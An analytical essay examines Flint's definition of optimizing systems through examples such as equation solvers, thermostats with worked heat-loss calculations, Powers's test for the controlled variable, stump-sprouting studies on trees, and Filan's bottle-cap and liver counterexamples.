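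The rarity of such cases is also a weak defense of the definition, since one clear case is enough to show that solving an optimization problem and being an optimizing system are different things. A better reply is to accept the difference, as Flint's essay already does when it classes a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass as an AI system but not an optimizing system. On this view, the algebraic solver calculates where the lowest point is, but nothing in the system moves toward it. Accepting the difference means that Flint's definition can't be a general account of what makes a program good at optimization.

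Another participant in the discussion suggested treating the program's initial state as the starting point, since a computer running a one-shot solver still follows a trajectory through its own states. This helps a little, because overwriting the output cell does no harm until the solver writes its answer, 2, there. But gradient descent also stops correcting its estimate once Flint's loop ends. The difference is therefore partly one of timing, though gradient descent also recovers when someone disturbs the number it is using to calculate the answer.

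### A loop that sets a variable to zero

We could make the algebraic solver robust by rerunning it every second, so that if someone overwrites its answer, the next run restores it. But rerunning the solver on an unchanging problem does little more than keep writing 2 into a memory cell, which a program can do without solving anything.

Another reader described a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If the variable has 64 bits, one pass of the loop changes any of its 2⁶⁴ possible values to 0, and the loop does this again after every overwrite. No value diverges or ends up at a second root. By Flint's test, the loop does better than the square-root program, although it never compares two values or calculates a slope.

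Flint could accept the loop as a weak optimizing system, like the ball in the valley, because the loop recovers from changes to only one variable. But the square-root program also recovers from changes to only one, and over a smaller range. Counting more variables wouldn't resolve this, since a program can contain any number of unused variables.

To tell the loop from the solver, we have to disturb the problem as well as the answer. Suppose memory holds the function 3x² − 12x + 20, and the target is the lowest point of whatever function is stored there. If someone changes the 12 to an 18, the solver writes 3 on its next run, while the loop goes on writing 0. The square-root program passes a similar test if we store the 2 in memory and make the target the square root of whatever number is there.

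This test works because we chose a target that moves when the stored problem changes. If the variable instead controlled a valve that had to stay shut, with 0 meaning shut, the target would be 0 whatever function was in memory. The loop would then pass the test when someone changed the 12 to an 18, and the solver would fail it.

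## A thermostat compared with a heater left on

A thermostat can keep a house at the same temperature for weeks, and so can a heater left on. Both also warm the house back up after someone lets cold air in. Like the solver and the loop that writes 0, they behave differently only when something else changes, in this case the weather.

A thermostat works through a *feedback loop*. Its sensor measures the temperature, and the thermostat compares this reading with the *set point*, the temperature on its dial. It switches the furnace on if the reading is too low and off if the reading is too high. The heat from the furnace then changes the next reading. Engineers call this feedback *negative* because the furnace's response shrinks the error that triggered it. A heater left on has no such loop, because the room's temperature doesn't affect how much heat it gives out.

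### One house heated in three ways

Suppose that warming a house by 1 °C takes 10 megajoules, and that the house loses 200 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. If T is the room temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and P the heating power in watts, then

10,000,000 × dT/dt = P − 200(T − T_out).

At constant power, the room settles at T_out + P/200, where it loses heat as fast as it gains it. The gap between the room's temperature and this final value shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 50,000 seconds, or 13.9 hours.

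It is 0 °C outside and the set point is 20 °C. Someone opens the doors until the room cools to 15 °C and then shuts them. The thermostat turns on the furnace, which gives 6 kilowatts and would eventually warm the room to 30 °C if left on. To reach 20 °C, the gap to 30 °C must shrink from 15 degrees to 10. This takes 13.9 × ln 1.5, or about 5.6 hours, and then the furnace switches off.

A heater fixed at 4 kilowatts also brings the room back toward 20 °C, because the house loses 4 kilowatts at that temperature. But the room warms more slowly as it gets closer, and takes 13.9 × ln 5, or about 22 hours, to come within a degree. With no heating, the room keeps cooling from 15 °C and is within a degree of 0 °C after about 38 hours.

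If we disturb only the room temperature, all three houses pass Flint's test. Whatever the starting temperature, the first two return to 20 °C and the third to 0 °C. The second and third recover only because a warmer room loses heat faster, much as the ball returns because the valley slopes.

Real thermostats switch the furnace on at a lower temperature than they switch it off, so that it doesn't start and stop every few seconds. If ours switches on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, the furnace runs for about 83 minutes and then stays off for about 42. The target set is then a cycle, and the state has to include whether the furnace is on, since a room at 20 °C may be warming or cooling. The calculations below ignore the gap between the two temperatures.

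### A colder day

The table gives the temperature at which each house settles if the outdoor temperature changes and stays at its new value.

| Outdoors | Thermostat | Heater fixed at 4 kW | No heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 10 °C |
| 0 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 °C |
| −5 °C | 20 °C | 15 °C | −5 °C |
| −15 °C | 15 °C | 5 °C | −15 °C |

At −5 °C, the house needs 5 kilowatts to stay at 20 °C. The thermostat supplies this by running the furnace five-sixths of the time instead of two-thirds. The fixed heater still gives 4 kilowatts, so its room falls to 15 °C. At −15 °C, the house would need 7 kilowatts, more than the furnace can give, so the furnace runs constantly and the room settles at 15 °C.

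The thermostat can therefore hold 20 °C only when the outdoor temperature is between −10 °C and 20 °C. In hotter weather it can only leave the furnace off. Near the cold end of the range, the room recovers slowly. At −9 °C, warming it from 15 °C to 20 °C takes about 25 hours. Below −10 °C, the thermostat and its furnace behave exactly like a 6-kilowatt heater left on.

### Whether the weather is part of the state

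The result of Flint's test depends on whether the state includes the outdoor temperature, much as it depended on whether the ball's state included its shape. If the outdoor temperature is included, a colder day is a perturbation, and the fixed heater fails to recover from it. Otherwise, the heater's failure in the cold doesn't affect the result.

Suppose the target is a room between 19 °C and 21 °C, and a perturbation sets the outdoor temperature anywhere from −20 °C to 20 °C, with equal probability, and leaves it there. The fixed heater reaches the target only if the outdoor temperature is within 1 °C of zero, or 5 percent of the time. The thermostat reaches it whenever the outdoor temperature is above −11 °C, or about 78 percent of the time. If the perturbation sets only temperatures from −20 °C to −12 °C, both fail every time.

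Flint asks for a physically closed system, which is a reason to include the weather, since heat is always flowing out through the walls. But then the law of motion has to cover the weather too. The calculation above assumed that the cold stays. Suppose instead that the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C for one day and then returns to 0 °C. The room with the fixed heater cools to about 15.9 °C during that day and is back within a degree of 20 °C about 20 hours after the cold ends.

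By the wording of Flint's definition, this house has recovered from the perturbation. So including the weather in the state isn't enough to distinguish the two systems. Either the cold has to last, or we have to require that the room stay near 20 °C during the cold snap as well as return there afterward.

The result also depends on the choice of target. The fixed heater keeps its room 20 degrees warmer than the outdoors in every row of the table, while the thermostat does so in only one. If that difference were the target, the fixed heater would pass the weather test and the thermostat would fail it. We can test the fixed heater against this target in another way by leaving a window ajar, so that the house loses 250 watts per degree instead of 200. The difference then falls to 16 degrees and stays there, because the heater's output is fixed. With the thermostat, the furnace raises its output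 to 5 kilowatts and the room stays at 20 °C.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

We know what a thermostat is for because somebody designed it, but an animal has no dial showing what it keeps constant. William Powers, a medical physicist who developed a theory of behavior based on feedback loops, wanted a way to find this out for animals and people. He described one, the *test for the controlled variable*, in *The Nature of Robots* (1979).

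The experimenter picks a variable, pushes it in different directions and by different amounts, and predicts what each push would do "assuming no control system is acting". If the actual effect matches the prediction, the experimenter has found no control system and the test ends. If the effect is much smaller, something may be pushing back. The experimenter then looks for whatever opposes the push and for the sensor it depends on, and blocks the sensor. If pushing the variable now has the predicted effect, the experimenter has found the control system.

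Powers illustrates this with a statue that hardly tilts when an experimenter pushes it. If an iron rod holds it up from behind, there is no control system, and the experimenter's prediction was wrong because it left out the rod. But suppose the base tilts against every push by just the right amount. Covering a nearby photocell only turns on the floodlights, and the statue still resists. When the experimenter disconnects four strain gauges in the base, the statue tilts.

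We can run the test on the three houses by making it 5 degrees colder outside. If nothing controls the room's temperature, the room should also get 5 degrees colder. This happens with the fixed heater and with no heating, so the test ends there for both. With the thermostat, the room doesn't get colder at all, and if we disconnect the sensor, the thermostat no longer controls the temperature.

The test can also distinguish the houses when we disturb only the room temperature, which Flint's test could not do. Without control, a third of a 5-degree drop disappears in 5.6 hours because heat passes through the walls. At that point, the room with the fixed heater is still 3.3 degrees too cold, as predicted, while the room with the thermostat is back at 20 °C. The experimenter has to measure early enough, because after a week the predicted effect is also practically zero and the two rooms look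 the same.

So Powers gains something by comparing the result with a baseline, which his procedure states as its third step. This baseline differs from the one in the removal counterfactual. Without the fixed heater, the room ends up at 0 °C instead of 20 °C, so the removal counterfactual attributes 20 degrees of warmth to the heater. Powers asks how much of a disturbance gets through. A 5-degree drop outdoors lowers the room temperature by 5 degrees whether the heater is running at 4 kilowatts or absent, so by his measure the heater does nothing to counter the disturbance.

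This also means that we don't have to choose between freezing the furnace and removing it, a choice that changed the score for the hand on the door. The equation for this house is linear, so both give the same prediction for the effect of the cold. In a nonlinear system, the predictions could differ, and the experimenter would have to choose.

The prediction can also go wrong in the same way as the one about the statue. Suppose the outdoor temperature swings 5 degrees above and below zero every day. With the fixed heater, the room swings by only about 1.3 degrees, because the house warms and cools too slowly to keep up. Someone who forgot that the house stores heat would predict a swing of 5 degrees. The walls would then seem to be controlling the temperature, although like the iron rod they are only part of the physics that the prediction left out.

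### Measuring how well something is controlled

Powers (1978) described a version of the test that gives a number in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, a year before he published the test's steps. A person watched four short bars of light on a screen, each moving up and down in its own random pattern, and held a handle that pushed two of the bars one way and the other two the opposite way. Powers asked the person to choose any one bar and keep it still. The experimenter then had to work out from the records which bar the person was controlling.

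The calculation uses the variance of each bar's position, which is the average squared distance from its mean. V_obs is the variance that the experimenter observes. V_exp is the variance to expect if the handle's movements had nothing to do with the disturbance, and it is the sum of the variance that each would cause by itself. Powers defines a stability factor:

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

If the bar moves as much as expected, S is zero. If the handle's movements cancel the disturbance, V_obs is small and S is negative. If they add to the disturbance, S is positive. For the bar the person was holding still, S was typically between −4 and −9, so it moved between a fifth and a tenth as much as expected. For the other bars, S was between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to zero in runs of ten minutes. When Powers covered the controlled bar with a strip of cardboard, the person could no longer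 hold it still, but covering the others made no difference.

To apply this measure to the house, it is easier to use a thermostat that adjusts the furnace smoothly. Suppose the furnace gives 4 kilowatts when the room is at 20 °C and another 800 watts for each degree below that. If it is −5 °C outside, the room settles at 19 °C, where the furnace gives 4.8 kilowatts. One degree of the 5-degree drop gets through. In general, if the furnace adds g watts per degree, the fraction that gets through is

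1 / (1 + g/200).

The ratio g/200 is the size of the *loop gain*, which measures how strongly the system responds to an error. It is 4 for this furnace and 0 for the fixed heater. A system can have any value in between, so in this respect, at least, being a thermostat is a matter of degree. Powers estimated a loop gain of at least 30 for most people who had practiced holding a single bar still. A furnace with a gain of 30 would let through only about 3 percent of the drop, or 0.16 degrees, as long as it had enough power.

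If the outdoor temperature varies slowly with a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the loop gain is 4, the room temperature has a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees. The furnace's changing output alone would make the room temperature vary with a standard deviation of 2.4 degrees. If the furnace and the weather were unrelated, their combined effect would have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.4²), or about 3.8 degrees. That is 6.4 times the observed figure, so S is −5.4, within the range that Powers found for people.

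The baseline in this calculation differs from the one in the nine steps that Powers published a year later. If we predict the room's variation with no control system acting, the furnace's output is constant and the weather alone gives a standard deviation of 3 degrees. This is 5 times the observed figure, so S is −4. The fixed heater's S is zero with either baseline.

The two baselines give more different results for a furnace whose output varies just as much but at random. With this furnace, the room varies by 3.8 degrees. The first baseline gives an S of zero, because the furnace's output is unrelated to the weather. The second gives about 0.2, because the room would be steadier if the output were constant. Powers's formula measures whether the actions are coordinated with the disturbance, and the procedure with the statue measures whether the variable is steadier than it would be if nothing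 acted on it.

Good control also makes the records misleading. In Powers's experiments, the correlation between the handle and the disturbance was usually above 0.99 in magnitude, although the person couldn't see the disturbance. The correlation between the handle and the controlled bar was usually below 0.1, although nothing else on the screen could guide the person's hand. Similarly, the furnace in a house with a good thermostat follows the weather closely while the room temperature barely changes. Someone who looked only at the furnace and the room might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

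The psychologist Richard Marken used the thermostat to answer critics who thought ordinary experiments could serve the same purpose as Powers's test. The critics proposed putting a small heater near the thermostat's sensor and watching the furnace cut back. In *You Say You Had a Revolution*, Marken (2009) points out that a system that controls humidity could respond the same way. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so a furnace that runs to keep a room dry would also cut back. To find out which variable the system controls, we have to disturb each one and check whether the system keeps it steady. If we add moisture to the air without warming it, the system that controls humidity will heat the room above 20 °C, and the thermostat won't.

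In Marken's test, the experimenter continues until convinced that every disturbance that should affect the variable has little or no effect, and even then draws only a tentative conclusion. No thermostat would pass this test if it were taken literally. Ours, for example, fails at −15 °C. Powers's procedure requires only that the system cancel disturbances "within some limits", but the experimenter must decide how wide those limits have to be.

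### Turning the dial and warming the sensor

The thermostat will keep the room at 17 °C if someone turns the dial down to 17, or leaves it at 20 and puts a lamp under the sensor to keep the sensor 3 degrees warmer than the room. Either way, the room returns to 17 °C if someone cools it. It also stays there when it is −5 °C outside, because the furnace can easily supply the 4.4 kilowatts needed. Judged by the room temperature, both changes give the system a new target, and both are small, so the thermostat is highly retargetable.

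Turning the dial lowers the sensor's temperature from 20 °C to 17 °C. When the lamp warms the sensor, the furnace cuts back until the sensor has cooled to the set point of 20 °C again. So if the target is a certain temperature at the sensor, the lamp is just another disturbance from which the system has recovered.

Powers's test supports this second description. If the furnace's output stayed constant, the lamp would warm the sensor by 3 degrees and have almost no effect on the rest of the room. Instead, the sensor stays at 20 °C and the room cools by 3 degrees. The effect on the sensor is much smaller than predicted and the effect on the room is much larger, so the thermostat is controlling the sensor's temperature. It holds the room at 20 °C only while the sensor and the room are at the same temperature. Powers concludes that a useful device needs a sensor that responds to what the user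 cares about and is shielded from everything else.

The people who live in the house can still treat the room as the target. They bought the thermostat to keep the room warm, and for them the lamp makes the thermostat fail. But the perturbation test gives different results for the two targets, and someone who never tampers with the sensor will not discover this.

Other kinds of tampering stop the thermostat from controlling the temperature at all. If the sensor sticks at 15 °C, the furnace never switches off, and the room ends up 30 degrees warmer than the outdoors, as it does with the heater left on. If the sensor sticks at 25 °C, the furnace never switches on, and the system behaves like the one with no heating.

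Weakening the furnace, like damaging the robot's motors, doesn't give the system a new target. With a 5-kilowatt furnace, the room still stays at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. With a 3-kilowatt furnace, the room settles at 15 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 10 °C when it is −5 °C outside. The system's target is still 20 °C, but the 3-kilowatt furnace is too weak to reach it.

The fixed heater may also have a knob. Turning it down from 4 to 3.4 kilowatts brings the room to 17 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and the room returns to that temperature after someone cools it. If we disturb only the room temperature, this looks the same as turning down the thermostat's dial. But when it is −5 °C outside, the room falls to 12 °C, because the knob sets how much heat the house gets and not, like the dial, a temperature.

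People and animals have no dial that an experimenter can turn. According to Powers, their set points come from processes inside them. Powers could ask someone to hold a bar of light in "some other position", but the person chose the position, which the records then showed. An experimenter can more easily interfere with what a person senses. Powers imagines a prism that swings slowly back and forth between the screen and the person's eyes. The person would still keep the image steady by moving the bar on the screen.

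A doctor does something similar when testing a knee reflex. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on the behavior of honey bees, explains the reflex in Powers's terms. The tap on the tendon stretches the muscle at the front of the thigh, and the muscle contracts to undo the stretch. The leg kicks for much the same reason that the room with the lamp gets colder. The system keeps the muscle's stretch constant, and the leg's position changes as a result.

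## A tree that grows back

A tree has no part that sets its height, but it usually grows to full size, and many trees grow back after someone cuts them down. Flint uses the tree as an example of a system that tends toward a target without any part directing it.

He imagines a sealed box 100 meters on each side, with fertile soil at the bottom, air above it and one tree. A state is an arrangement of all the atoms in the box. Nearly all arrangements are a uniform haze of gas. A tiny fraction contain soil, and a far smaller fraction contain a living tree. The target set consists of the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as it can. The tree's height is limited because it has to move sugar up and down its trunk. Branches can fork and leaves can sprout in many places, so the target set contains many arrangements.

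According to Flint, the basin contains every state with a viable tree, even if the tree is still a seed in the ground. We can move soil around, pull off leaves or saw off a branch, and the tree still grows to full size, though perhaps in a different shape. Flint says that even if we cut through the base of the trunk, the tree will sprout a new trunk and grow again, and that no machine could recover from damage like that.

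Flint's definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but for the tree he compares it with all the ways of arranging the atoms. The basin is also a tiny fraction of those arrangements, so the target set could be tiny by his comparison without being small relative to the basin. One reader argued, using the example of a mushroom in a sealed box, that growth leads to states with more possible arrangements. This objection about entropy also applies to billiard balls.

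### No part to remove

In the valley, we could delete the robot and keep the ball, but deleting the tree leaves only soil and air. A full-grown tree then has practically no chance of appearing, so Yudkowsky's formula gives an enormous score. That score shows only that a tree won't appear in a box without one, because we deleted both the thing that was going to grow and whatever made it grow.

Removing a smaller part doesn't help much. The tree dies without its roots or without the light that shines into the box, so the removal counterfactual assigns full credit to each, as it does to each link of a chain.

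Flint considers whether the tree's DNA could be the part that optimizes. DNA stays the same throughout the tree's life, and a microscopic change to it can disable the tree, much as a flipped bit can disable the robot. But each cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies rarely affects the tree's growth. DNA also does nothing by itself, because the cell has to make proteins from it and the rest of the tree has to supply energy, water and nutrients.

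Flint says that changing the shape of the tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once. He therefore considers the tree more retargetable than the ball but less than the robot. Gardeners can change the leaves more easily by cutting off the top of a fruit tree and grafting on a twig of another variety. The tree then grows back with that variety's leaves and fruit. Grafting is not a microscopic change, but it does not alter the DNA in the roots and trunk.

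Natural selection is another candidate for the optimizer. It explains why trees exist, but it acted before anyone sealed the box. Inside, a single tree grows from a seed, and we can't point to a region of the box that contains natural selection the way we can point to the robot. Flint concludes that the tree doesn't divide into an optimizer and an object that it optimizes.

### How often a stump sprouts

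Flint doesn't say what kind of tree is in the box, but its chances after felling depend heavily on the species. Most conifers, such as spruces and firs, die if cut below the lowest living branch. Broadleaved trees survive more often, but their rates vary widely. Atwood, Fox and Loftis (2009), in *Effects of alternative silviculture on stump sprouting in the southern Appalachians*, compared several ways of harvesting a forest and counted the stumps that sprouted. The table gives their highest rates for one of the two regions they studied, along with survival rates from *Sprout Regeneration of Shrub Willows after Cutting*. Coppice is woodland that people cut repeatedly and allow to regrow from the stumps.

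| Trees | After cutting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two species of shrub willow | over 96% of stumps survived | *Sprout Regeneration of Shrub Willows after Cutting* |
| Eucalyptus coppice | 81–91% survived | *Sprout Regeneration of Shrub Willows after Cutting* |
| Oak coppice | 84–86% survived | *Sprout Regeneration of Shrub Willows after Cutting* |
| Chestnut oak | 77% sprouted | Atwood and colleagues |
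| Red maple | 67% sprouted | Atwood and colleagues |
| Red oaks | 60% sprouted | Atwood and colleagues |
| White oaks and hickories | 26% sprouted | Atwood and colleagues |

Some trees are hard to kill by cutting. *The Invasive Ailanthus altissima*, a review of the tree-of-heaven, reports that cutting alone killed only 21.3 percent of the trees in one study and 52 percent in another. Repeated cutting increases the number of shoots. The longleaf pine also resprouts, which is unusual for a conifer. *Size Dependency of Post-Disturbance Recovery of Multi-Stemmed Resprouting Trees* reports that at least 90 percent of the trees resprouted in each of six species, including the longleaf pine.

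The chance that a stump sprouts depends on the tree's size as well as its species. Ward and Williams (2018), in *Effect of Tree Diameter, Canopy Position, Age, and Browsing on Stump Sprouting*, found that in southern New England, thicker upland oaks, red maples, sugar maples and black birches were less likely to sprout than thinner ones. At the sizes loggers usually sell, red maples were twice as likely to sprout as upland oaks. Forest Encyclopedia's *Predicting Stump Sprout Dynamics* states that all oaks have some potential to sprout, but generally do so less often when they are older, thicker or on better sites. The fertile soil in Flint's box may therefore not help a felled oak sprout.

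For *Resprouting Response among Savanna Tree Species in Relation to Stem Size*, Monegi, Mkhize and colleagues (2023) cut trees of 12 species in South Africa and counted the new shoots nine months later. All 12 species resprouted, but in nearly all of them thicker stems scored lower on shoot production. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score is the number of shoots divided by the stem's diameter. A stump twice as thick with the same number of shoots scores half as much.

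One possible reason large old stumps die, according to *Sprout Regeneration of Shrub Willows after Cutting*, is that their sprouts can't feed such a big root system. If so, felling is most dangerous to a tree that has nearly reached Flint's target. The ball in the valley, by contrast, can withstand the hardest push when it is already at the bottom.

Recovery also depends on nearby trees. For most of the oaks in the Appalachian study, sprouting fell by about 2 percent for each additional square meter of trunk cross-section per hectare that the loggers left standing. Monegi and colleagues found no such effect in the savanna, perhaps because the trees there are less crowded. Flint's tree is alone in its box, so it should be more likely to recover.

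A stump that sprouts may still die later. Keyser and Zarnoch (2014), in *Stump sprout dynamics in response to reductions in stand density*, found that three years after cutting, stump survival was 38 percent lower for oak and hickory than for sourwood, and 32 percent lower than for red maple. Even a sprout that survives three years is far from a full-grown tree. So Flint's claim that a felled tree grows back is true of many young broadleaved trees but a poor description of a large white oak or a spruce.

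### A ring of bark

Flint mentions pulling a piece of bark off a tree as a disturbance that hardly affects its growth, but the effect depends on the shape of the piece. The inner bark carries sugar from the leaves down to the roots, while the wood beneath it carries water up. If someone removes a complete ring of bark, which foresters call *girdling*, the leaves still get water but the roots get no sugar from above the ring. The roots live on what they have stored, and when that runs out the tree may die.

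The ring can be very narrow. For *11C-PET imaging reveals transport dynamics and sectorial plasticity of oak phloem*, researchers girdled two-year-old oaks about 110 centimeters tall and 1.3 centimeters thick by removing a ring of bark 1 centimeter wide, with an area of about 4 square centimeters. A strip of the same area running up the stem, 1 centimeter wide and 4 centimeters long, would have interrupted only a quarter of the stem's circumference, leaving the rest to carry sugar.

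Felling one of these small oaks would remove nearly everything above the ground. But the trees had no branches below the ring, so girdling cut off the roots' supply of new sugar as completely as felling would have. Measured by the amount of material removed, girdling is a much smaller disturbance than felling and the same size as cutting the upright strip.

Girdling doesn't always kill a plant. In *Stem girdling evidences a trade-off between cambial activity and sprouting*, the stem stopped thickening just below the girdle almost at once, and many new shoots sprouted there. After about 48 days, most plants in one of the girdled groups had also grown new tissue across the wound, and the stem began to thicken at similar rates above and below it. But in a forest experiment in the northeastern United States, girdling eliminated all the eastern hemlock saplings in the treated plots, according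 to *Foundation species loss affects vegetation structure more than ecosystem function*.

This makes one of Flint's two measures of robustness, the size of the disturbance a system can absorb, hard to apply. Every kick below a certain speed was harmless to the ball, but neither the weight nor the area of what we remove from a tree gives a similar limit. We could measure how much of the sugar supply we interrupt, which would rank girdling close to felling, but we would have to know how a tree works before we could choose that measure.

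### What "viable" means

Flint says that the tree will reach full size from any state in which it is viable. If "viable" means that the tree will grow to full size when left alone, the claim can't be false. If a felled white oak never sprouts, for example, we can say that the stump wasn't viable.

Any basin is defined by outcomes. But for the ball, we could use the height of the crest to predict which kicks it would recover from, then test the prediction by kicking it. A useful account of the tree's basin would also have to identify in advance which states belong to it, using something other than what the tree later does.

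Foresters can partly predict whether a tree will grow back after it is cut. For *Predicting stump sprouting and competitive success of five oak species*, researchers measured 2,188 oaks in southern Indiana before clear-cutting and returned after 1, 5 and 10 years. They used each tree's age and diameter and the quality of the site to predict whether its stump would have a living sprout after one year, and a successfully competing one after five or ten. These predictions are more informative than calling a tree viable because they can turn out wrong. They are probabilities because the foresters know only a few facts about each tree's state.

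Flint uses "viable" the same way elsewhere. He describes a gradient descent program's basin as the states in which a viable computer is running the program. But a working computer running his square-root program stops with an error if the estimate is 30. Either this state is in Flint's basin and doesn't lead to the target, or "viable" has to mean that the computer will find the answer.

The target set has a similar weakness. Flint describes a full-grown tree as one with as many branches and leaves as it can support, given the air, the soil and its own biology. Air is about 0.04 percent carbon dioxide, so the air in a box this size contains roughly 200 kilograms of carbon, enough for about 400 kilograms of dry wood. A big oak contains several tons. Unless rotting matter in the soil released more carbon, the oak would stop growing while still fairly small, and it would count as full-grown by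 Flint's description. To test whether a tree reaches the target, we have to specify a size beforehand.

### Leaves, knives and natural targets

One reader objected that a dead leaf would qualify on the same terms as the tree, because it turns into soil from almost any starting state. Flint replied that decay increases entropy, so its end states make up most of the possible states and aren't a small target. The reader then suggested, as further examples, a green leaf that turns yellow in the sun and a knife that gets blunt because nobody sharpens it.

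Disturbing these systems doesn't rule them out as optimizing systems. If we wet the leaf, it dries again, but if we paint it green, it stays green. If we sharpen the knife once and give it back to the cook, the cook will eventually blunt it again. So the kitchen tends toward a blunt knife and recovers from sharpening, even though the cook would prefer a sharp one. Flint could accept the kitchen as another weak optimizing system, like the ball.

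Counting the disturbances each system can withstand doesn't always favor the tree, either. A dead leaf will still turn into soil if we tear it, crush it or move it across the garden, and it will do so more reliably than a felled white oak will grow back into a tree. So something about the tree's target must distinguish it from the leaf.

Another participant argued that we can always define a system's target set to include whatever states it ends up in. Flint answered that most systems, once disturbed, don't end up in any small set of states. The participant accepted this but replied that the definition then depends on how we measure smallness. *Defining optimization* discusses a similar problem, that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. It doesn't treat this as a serious threat, but says a good definition has to clear it up.

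Another reader doubted that smallness is what guides people. On this view, we say a system optimizes when its end states seem to us to belong together, and what seems to belong together depends on what we have seen before. The effect can also reinforce itself, because people who see certain states as a natural group build systems to reach them, and others who grow up around those systems come to see the same group as natural.

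Whether a resprouting tree has recovered depends on the grouping. Of the trees that resprouted in *Size Dependency of Post-Disturbance Recovery of Multi-Stemmed Resprouting Trees*, 73 percent had more stems than before. Someone who wants firewood would say the resprouted trees have recovered, but someone who wants a single straight trunk would say most of them haven't, unless the extra stems die later. In the girdled hemlock plots, tree seedlings, especially black birch and red maple, reached a density of about 35 per square meter. None had grown into a sapling by 2009, but if they survive, the plots will have recovered as woodland but not as hemlock forest.

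### A goal that comes from staying alive

Some theorists of biology think that a living system has a target of its own, which an observer can discover but doesn't choose. López-Díaz and Gershenson defend such a view in *A Matter of Time* (2026). They consider a return to an attractor "too permissive" as a sufficient condition for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all remain stable, but the standard by which each succeeds or fails has a different origin. A thermostat's standard comes from its user, while a cell's comes from the cell itself, because it must keep rebuilding its own parts or fall apart.

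In their theory, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures it depends on while taking in matter and energy from outside. It is goal-directed if it tends to maintain the organization that keeps it alive. It is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They don't treat these conditions as steps on a ladder of evolution, and they accept that there will be exceptions.

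This gives us a reason to treat the tree differently from the dead leaf and the knife. A tree's leaves make the sugar that feeds its roots, the roots supply the leaves with water, and the tree uses some of the sugar to build the bark that carries it. Girdling breaks this cycle, and the plants that grew new tissue across the wound restored it. A dead leaf doesn't rebuild anything it needs to remain a leaf, and a knife doesn't repair its edge.

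It also suggests a way to define "viable" without referring to full size. A viable tree could be one that is currently rebuilding the parts it depends on. But a tree can meet this definition and still be outside Flint's basin. A girdled tree, for example, may keep its leaves green and grow thicker above the ring even though its roots are starving and it will soon die.

The theory also gives the tree a different target from Flint's. A shrub willow harvested every few years may go on living without ever reaching full size, so it misses Flint's target but still maintains itself. Trees also reproduce, and Monegi and colleagues note that while some woody plants persist by resprouting, others put more into producing seeds. López-Díaz and Gershenson account for reproduction too, because they count a part as functional if it helps to maintain or reproduce the organization it belongs to.

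López-Díaz and Gershenson's objection doesn't refute Flint's definition, since they are defining agency and he is defining optimization. Flint agrees that the tree and the ball are optimizing systems without being goal-directed agents, and he emphasizes that no part of the tree does the optimizing. But one of his readers pointed out that a tree can behave like an agent without having such a part. Its roots grow toward water, and it drops its leaves as if it were predicting winter. If the tree's own organization produces this anticipation, the tree may be an agent by López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard, although it isn't one by Flint's.

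## A bottle cap, a liver and a Go player with a substitute

Flint's tree has no part that does the optimizing, but people usually call a particular thing, such as a robot or a person, an optimizer. One could test whether something is an optimizer with a removal counterfactual, by considering what would get worse without it. Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, has described cases in which this test gives the wrong answer.

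Filan objects to any definition based on this comparison, including Yudkowsky's measure. His first counterexample, which came from Abram Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. If an open bottle stays full for a month only one time in 64, the cap scores 6 bits for keeping the water in. But the cap is just a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

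*Defining optimization* treats the capped bottle as the standard example of a wider problem. A very small change can greatly reduce the number of states a system can reach later, even when nobody would say the change added an optimizer.

Filan concedes that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap because it is simpler to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimizer. He is uneasy about this defense, since a system may optimize badly, in complicated ways predictable from its source code, and still be an optimizer. So he adds a second counterexample that is hard to describe simply, his own liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, the liver could do hardly anything else that would make him much richer. By the removal counterfactual, his liver is therefore excellent at optimizing his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate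 to say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

One reader tried to repair the definition by suggesting that the comparison might identify things "downstream from an optimizer", since the cap and the liver both come from real optimizers, a designer and evolution. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without it. The reader added that the optimizer has to be one of the thing's causes, which excludes the crust. But evolution did produce the liver, and it did not select livers for their effect on bank balances.

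Another reader pointed out that the liver affects Filan's income only through his health, so it would be better to call the liver a health optimizer. By the same argument, we should describe the liver's physical effects in more and more detail, until we say only that it optimizes for exactly the effects it has. To stop before that, we have to prefer simple descriptions, but a description that seems simple to a medical researcher may not seem simple to anyone else.

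### Spilled water and a guarded chess position

Flint applies his definition to the bottle, the cap and the water together. The target set contains the states in which all the water is inside the bottle. If we put a drop on the table, the cap does nothing to bring it back, so the basin contains only the same states as the target set. Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, so the capped bottle is not an optimizing system. He compares it to a rock on a beach, which stays a rock but doesn't turn anything into one.

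One critic of the essay argued that Flint had chosen to describe the basin as equal to the target set. She imagined the bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. All the water in the room eventually ends up in the bottle. The cap would need a source of energy, because a passive one would violate the second law of thermodynamics. If we describe the basin as the states with all the water in the bottle, this cap fails the test, as the ordinary one does.

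But if the basin is the set of all starting states from which the system reaches the target, we can't choose it and have to find it by putting water in different places and waiting. The one-way cap then has a basin as large as the room, and the ordinary cap still doesn't meet the definition.

The ordinary cap does count as an optimizing system for some other targets. One reader noted that it springs back to its own shape after a slight bend. Another pointed out that water in an upturned cap evaporates, so the cap tends to end up dry. Flint replied that he had meant a cap on a bottle, and accepted that a container would be an optimizing system if it evaporated water poured anywhere into it and condensed the water in the middle. These are weak cases, like the ball in the valley, and they don't change the verdict on keeping water in.

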